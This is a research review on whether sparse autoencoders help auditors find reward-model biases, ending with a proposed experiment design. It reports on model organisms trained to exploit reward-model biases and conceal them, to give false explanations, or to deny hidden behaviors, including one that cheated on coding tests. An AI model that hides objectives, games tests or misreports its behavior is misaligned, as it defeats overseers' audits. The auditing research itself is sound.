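Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned spelling, capitals or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. Web-address latents, such as the one for the slash after ".com", also track surface patterns, so they may be among the least stable. But Gerasimov and colleagues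 did not test reward models, and a small effect on a language model's predictions doesn't imply a small effect on a reward model's score.

### Stable groups of unstable latents

Unstable latents may still belong to a stable group. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different SAEs lay mostly in the same region of activation space, although the SAEs divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the concepts in a single plane. The other 80 concepts reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

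For example, suppose one SAE has three latents along the perpendicular directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and a second SAE has three along $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$, $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ and $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$. The second set is also perpendicular and covers the same three dimensions, so the two groups can represent exactly the same vectors. But no cosine between the two sets is above 0.67, so none of the latents match at a cutoff of 0.7.

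An auditor should therefore compare whole groups between training runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent than individual latents. The adjusted Rand index doesn't apply directly, because the SAEs from two runs contain different latents. Restricting it to matched latents would leave out the unstable ones and make the groups look more stable than they are.

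The auditor can compare the groups' effects instead, by extending the test that Li used for single latents in vision models. Let $\Delta_G(x)$ be the change in answer $x$'s score when the auditor ablates a group from the first SAE, and $\Delta_{G'}(x)$ the change for the corresponding group from the second. The error is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum_x\big(\Delta_{G'}(x)-\Delta_G(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x\Delta_G(x)^2},$$

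and the groups pass if it is at most 0.25, as in Li's tests. Suppose ablating the first group raises the scores of three answers by 1.2, 1.0 and 0, and ablating the second raises them by 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The error is $0.09/2.44=0.04$, so the groups pass. As with single latents, the test needs answers that separate concepts that usually occur together.

In one of Li's settings, 208 of 512 pairs failed the test even though their encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine above 0.7. The test seems sound, because no pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or compared latents with those of an SAE with random decoder directions.

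Another of Li's results is less encouraging for groups. Li tried to reproduce the effects of latents without a close match, using a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 attempts, and at most 11 succeeded. Even if two SAEs cover the same region, their latents may fire on different inputs there. But Li was trying to reproduce single latents, and the effect of a whole group might be easier to reproduce. Nobody has tested this on a reward model.

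### Why stability is not enough

Smaller dictionaries tend to be more stable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents with a match in a retrained SAE fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAE also had twice as many latents active at once. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found matches for 93.3% of latents in an SAE with 15 latents. In Li's vision models, halving the dictionary on one layer raised the share of pairs with the same effect from 41% to 70%.

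An auditor who chose the granularity by stability alone would tend to choose the coarsest option, because a single group containing every latent would be perfectly stable. Stability is a better guide when the auditor also records how much of a known concept's effect the groups capture and how often they fire when the concept is absent.

Stability can still reveal problems that descriptions miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents found with an ordinary network disappeared, yet automatic descriptions of the remaining latents could still score well. An auditor who checked only the descriptions might not have noticed the problem.

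But training runs can agree on results that are wrong. In Plascencia's experiment, the 20 runs with the larger dictionary had almost identical loss curves, but they recovered very few of the known concepts. If a reward model's SAEs behaved the same way, an auditor could retrain them many times, get similar results each time, and still miss most of what the reward model responds to.

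## Testing whether auditors recognize the concept

A grouping can score well on every validity index and still leave an auditor unable to name the concept. *What's In My Human Feedback?* had researchers rate latents from finished descriptions, so they did not have to find anything themselves. A harder test is to plant a known property in a model and see whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. Models trained to have a known flaw are called model organisms.

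### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a language model with a hidden objective. According to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, they had trained the model to exploit biases in the reward models used for RLHF and to conceal this. In the replication, Anthropic began by training Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available language model, on invented documents describing 52 supposed reward-model biases.

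Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. If we treat the teams as equally likely to succeed, three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. We also can't tell from four results how much SAEs contributed, because the teams may have differed in skill and approach as well as tools.

The audited model was a language model, not a reward model. Auditors could ask it questions, and its answers could show a bias directly. A reward model returns only a number, although auditors can have it score as many answers as they like. Finding one hidden objective is also easier than naming each of the 52 biases, and auditing a reward model is closer to the second task.

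### AI auditors with different tools

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because nobody can play again after learning the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to admit to the behavior. The agent could chat with a model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior.

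With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tools had another language model write many varied prompts and return the audited model's responses, and the best of these raised the success rate to 58.0%. SAEs provided little benefit overall for any of the training methods.

SAEs helped a great deal with one behavior, a model's bias against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs it succeeded in 8, because latents for regulation and for criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But with each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

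Another case resembles the web-address latents, where each latent shows only a fragment of the concept. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE produced a relevant description, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap.

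Part of the difficulty may be that the tools leave out cause and effect. Researchers at Anthropic gave an agent the output of several interpretability tools and had it judge claims that a feature of a prompt causes a behavior. The output almost always described both the feature and the behavior but almost never how they were causally linked, so the agent had to infer the link, often from thousands of tokens of text. In an audit of a reward model, ablation can provide this causal information.

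*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measures how much tools help an auditor who sees only a limited amount of a model's behavior. The researchers trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. They trained some versions to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give false explanations, and some to give none. The auditor, a language model, saw ten of a version's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and wrote down its guess at the rule. A second language model applied that guess to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of new cases predicted correctly.

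| What the auditor saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Relevance patching uses a modified backward pass through the network to estimate how much each word of the input affects the decision. It was useful whether or not the models told the truth, while SAE latents added nothing. The latents also did no better than chance at distinguishing facts the rule used from those it ignored. A latent for a car's color fires when the text mentions the color, even if color has no effect on the decision.

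Zhong and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which latents to show, and the results differed by only about two percentage points. They did not vary the dictionary size or merge latents. They also used public SAEs that predate the hidden rules, so these SAEs might not represent the rules well. An auditor who trains an SAE on the reward model itself would not have this problem.

### When tools help and when they mislead

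Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, point out that training can damage a model organism. The *Pando* models they tested had lost about 14% of their score on a test of general conversation. They retrained 80 of these models with a method that preserved more of the original abilities. The logit lens, an interpretability tool that reads likely next words from the middle of the network, improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability. When a tool fails in such a study, the damage to the model may therefore be part of the reason.

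They also trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to have one of three biases on medical exam questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Of these, 163 versions learned their bias well enough to audit. The auditor, another language model, started with ten of a model's answers. Three came from cases that could trigger the bias, two from similar cases with a different kind of patient, and five from unrelated questions. The three sets had similar accuracy, so the auditor could not find the bias just by studying the wrong answers. It then had up to 15 turns to try cases of its own, and a judge rated its conclusion from 1 to 5.

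In some audits, the auditor also saw the 50 most active SAE latents for the question and for the response. The latents' descriptions came from hospital notes so that they would make sense in a medical context. SAEs and two other tools helped auditors find the racial bias, but the tools tended to hinder them on the age bias. One of the tools, which pushes the model's activations toward honesty, lowered the average rating there by 0.21 points.

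The tools helped with the racial bias, which was also the easiest to find without them. When these models gave a biased answer, their written reasoning mentioned race as a reason 79% of the time. The figure was 44% for the gender bias and 9% for the age bias. A reward model writes no reasoning, so the age bias is the closest comparison.

A false lead caused one of the failures. In a single response, the honesty tool led a model to mention lithium, a drug the case did not involve. The auditor suspected a shortcut from bipolar disorder to lithium, spent an entire run on it, and never tested the patient's age. Its average rating for that model fell from 3.11 to 1.00. A mislabeled latent at the top of a list could waste an auditor's time in the same way.

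### What merging can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, provide a way to think about how useful a list of latents could be. They define the value of information by how much it improves a decision. Suppose a decision-maker observes a signal $v$ and chooses an action $a$, whose payoff $u(a,s)$ depends on an unknown state $s$. The best possible average payoff is

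$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid v\big]\Big],$$

and the value of the signal is $R_V$ minus the best average payoff without it.

An explanation computed only from a model's input and output provably cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it contains no new information. The same argument applies to merging latents. A group's activation is computed from the activations of its members, so an ideal auditor with the full list of latents would gain nothing from seeing them in groups. Merging can only help auditors who have limited time or attention, or who fail to notice a pattern, so its benefit has to be measured on real auditors.

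In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues give a simulated judge between one and five SAE latents. With so few latents, granularity affects even an ideal judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge has to guess which of two answers a reward model scores higher. In 30% of pairs, exactly one answer contains a web address, and the reward model prefers the other answer in 90% of those pairs. On all other pairs, the judge can only guess at random. A single latent for web addresses would raise the judge's accuracy from 50% to $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.5=62\%$. If the concept is split into six equal latents that never fire together, one of them raises accuracy only to 52%, and five raise it to 60%. Merging the six into one entry would give the judge the full 62% and leave four places for other concepts.

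Real auditors may gain much less than this. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions.

### Finding biases without SAEs

The simplest way to look for a reward model's biases is to read the answers it scores highest. Suppose an auditor collects many answers to each prompt, and the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the reward model adds 1.2 points for a concept that appears in 2% of answers, the concept will appear in about 8% of the top-scoring 1%. An attentive reader might notice that. If the reward model adds only 0.2 points, the concept will appear in about 2.6% of them, which nobody would notice by reading. Reading also helps little when the concept is hard to see or always occurs with good writing.

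A language model can do much of the reading. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had one repeatedly propose and refine possible biases. The method recovered known biases and found new ones in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model that often favored answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. Unlike the audits described so far, this method was tested on actual reward models.

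*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to explain reward models. The explainer reads two answers, is told which one scored higher, and lists specific behaviors that may account for the difference. To test an explanation, another model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. He and colleagues then trained the explainer to prefer explanations that pass. The table compares a 4-billion-parameter version with GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model that also wrote the explainer's first training examples.

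| Reward model | Explanations that pass both edits: GPT-4o | Explanations that pass both edits: RewardExplainer | Preferences predicted correctly: GPT-4o | Preferences predicted correctly: RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 35.6% | 48.4% | 74.6% | 91.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% | 41.4% | 79.2% | 86.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 42.9% | 76.9% | 86.8% |

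Even after training, more than half of the explanations failed at least one edit test. Some of these explanations may still be correct, since rewriting an answer can change more than the intended behavior. The high accuracy at predicting preferences is limited evidence that the explanations are correct, because the explainer knows which answer scored higher and can describe something distinctive about it without finding the real reason for its score.

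He and colleagues did not compare their explainer with SAEs, so the results don't show which would serve an auditor better. Working in plain language also still requires choosing a granularity. They ask for "atomic" behaviors, but "contains a web address" and "links to a shop" could both count as atomic, and both could pass the edits.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for changes in a language model after further training. They run the original and the retrained model on the same ordinary text and record which tokens have a higher probability under the retrained model. The tokens that most often show the largest increases are clues to what the model learned. For example, a model trained on documents about baking cakes might assign "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated text. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to more than a third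 of the biases.

When a model has learned several things, the researchers sort the tokens into topics and must choose how many topics to use. For a model trained on documents about both cakes and computer code, one topic contained baking terms, another contained mostly coding terms, and a third contained fragments of words in capitals from the documents' headings. "Cake" appeared in all three. Like an SAE, this method can split one concept across several topics or mix several concepts in one.

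Diff Mining can't be applied directly to a reward model because reward models don't predict tokens. An auditor could instead use it to compare a language model before and after it is trained on the reward model's scores. This would reveal only those biases in the reward model that the language model has already learned to exploit.

These methods set a high standard for SAEs, which are more likely to be worth the effort for concepts that nobody thinks to propose.

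### How a convincing label can be wrong

An auditor may also recognize a concept that isn't there. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that distinguish good reasoning from bad. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a language model's activations for 2,000 solutions, half of which had received a high reward during reinforcement learning and half a low one.

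The two kinds of solution overlapped almost completely across all the latents, with a silhouette score of 0.005. When the researchers kept only the latents that individually separated the two kinds and projected the result onto a plane, the score rose to 0.79. An auditor who saw this projection could easily have labeled the latents "good reasoning".

However, much of the difference was whether the solution was complete. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% put their final answer in a box, the usual format for math problems, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. Classifying solutions as high- or low-reward by the box alone would be right 65% of the time. A classifier that used only the box, the solution's length and whether the reasoning section ended properly reached an AUC of 0.70. One that used the words of the text reached 0.75 on solutions it had not seen, without access to the network's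 activations.

The selection of latents also exaggerated the result, because the researchers chose latents for separating these 2,000 solutions and then measured how well they separated the same solutions. When they repeated the procedure with a public SAE trained on ordinary text, the silhouette was only 0.02. The reward-based selection may not have caused this difference, because the public SAE had never been trained on this kind of text.

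Nagilla and colleagues studied a language model's activations, but the same mistake is easy to make with a reward model. Merging latents could make it worse, because several latents that all respond to completeness would look like strong evidence for whatever name the auditor gives the group. To check the label "good reasoning", an auditor needs solutions that have either good reasoning or completeness but not both, such as a finished solution with a false step and a sound one that stops before the last line. If the latents fire on the first but not the second, the label is wrong.

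### An experiment on granularity

None of these studies varied the dictionary size or merged latents and then measured whether auditors could recognize a reward model's biases. An experiment could combine the planted biases from the auditing games with the groupings described earlier to test this.

The experimenters would first plant about 20 biases, spread across several copies of a reward model. They could plant each one by taking existing comparisons, adding the concept to one answer in each, and training the model to prefer the other answer. Some of the concepts should be rare and some should vary by degree, like the known concepts used to choose a dictionary size. Other biases should have exceptions, such as a penalty for web addresses that does not apply to encyclopedias. The training data for these biases also need comparisons in which the exception applies, so that the reward model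 doesn't learn too broad a rule.

Before any audit, the experimenters should edit answers to confirm that each planted bias changes the score by the intended amount. They should run the same test on the original reward model. If it already penalized web addresses, auditors who found the penalty might be detecting the original bias rather than the planted one. The experimenters should also check that the altered model ranks ordinary answers about as accurately as the original, since *Pando* shows how easily planting a behavior can damage a model.

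Next, they would train SAEs of three sizes, such as 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents. From each size they would make four lists, either merged or unmerged and drawn from either one layer or several, for 12 kinds of list in total. Every list should have the same number of entries, ranked by their effect on the score, and every entry should show the same number of example answers. Otherwise, a merged list might help only because it shows auditors more text.

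The experiment also needs two control conditions. In the first, auditors receive groups of randomly chosen latents that match the real groups in size and in how often they fire. If these auditors do as well as those with the merged list, the grouping isn't helping. In the second, auditors have no SAEs, but they can read high-scoring answers and ask a language model for suggestions. Auditors in every condition should be able to edit answers and see the new scores. A few should receive a reward model with no planted biases, so that no auditor can assume there is something to find.

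Scoring a single correct guess, as in *AuditBench*, would reward auditors who list every common bias they can think of. The experiment should measure four things:

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Correct naming | A judge who doesn't know which list the auditor used compares the name with the planted bias, and records whether it is too narrow, too broad or right |
| Time | Minutes until the first correct name, with unsuccessful auditors recorded as not finding it within the limit |
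| False alarms | The number of named concepts that don't change the score when someone adds them to answers or removes them |
| Predictions | How often the auditor correctly predicts which of two new answers scores higher |

The new answers should separate each bias from whatever usually occurs with it, for example by including advertisements without web addresses. An auditor who has named the wrong concept will then make wrong predictions, even if the name sounds right to the judge. Recording whether each name is too narrow or too broad would show directly how dictionary size affects recognition. Auditors with the largest dictionary might, for instance, write "penalizes links to shops" when the bias covers all links.

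### How many audits the experiment needs

Suppose auditors recognize a planted bias 40% of the time with one list and 60% of the time with another. Let an audit be one auditor's search for one bias. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of audits needed for each list is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.24+0.24)}{0.20^2}\approx 95 .$$

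The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 20 audits per list, that chance would be about 25%, so a study that small would give only weak evidence against a benefit from merging if it found none.

To learn whether merging helps on average, the experimenters can pool the lists into two groups, six merged and six unmerged. They then need 95 audits per group, or 190 in total. But the benefit of merging probably depends on dictionary size, since a small dictionary has fewer split concepts to merge. Testing whether merging helps 20 percentage points more in the largest dictionary than in the smallest takes about 189 audits for each combination of size and merging. Each combination has two lists, so this comes to about 95 audits per list, or 1,140 for all 12. The two control conditions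 would add 190.

These figures assume that the audits are independent. If each auditor looks for five biases, their results will tend to be correlated, because a skilled auditor will tend to do well on all five. With a correlation of 0.1, the experiment needs $1+(5-1)\times0.1=1.4$ times as many audits. The full design would then take 1,862 audits, or 373 auditors, which is feasible with AI agents but not with people. A smaller study with people could compare one merged list with one unmerged list, using 266 audits by 54 people.

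Adding auditors can't make up for testing too few biases, because a method's benefit can vary widely from one bias to another. In *AuditBench*, SAEs were very useful for one hidden behavior and of little use for most others. Suppose merging raises recognition by 20 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points across biases. Even if the experimenters could measure the benefit for each bias perfectly, they would need about $(2.8\times30/20)^2\approx18$ biases for an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit. With eight biases, a few unusual ones could determine the result.
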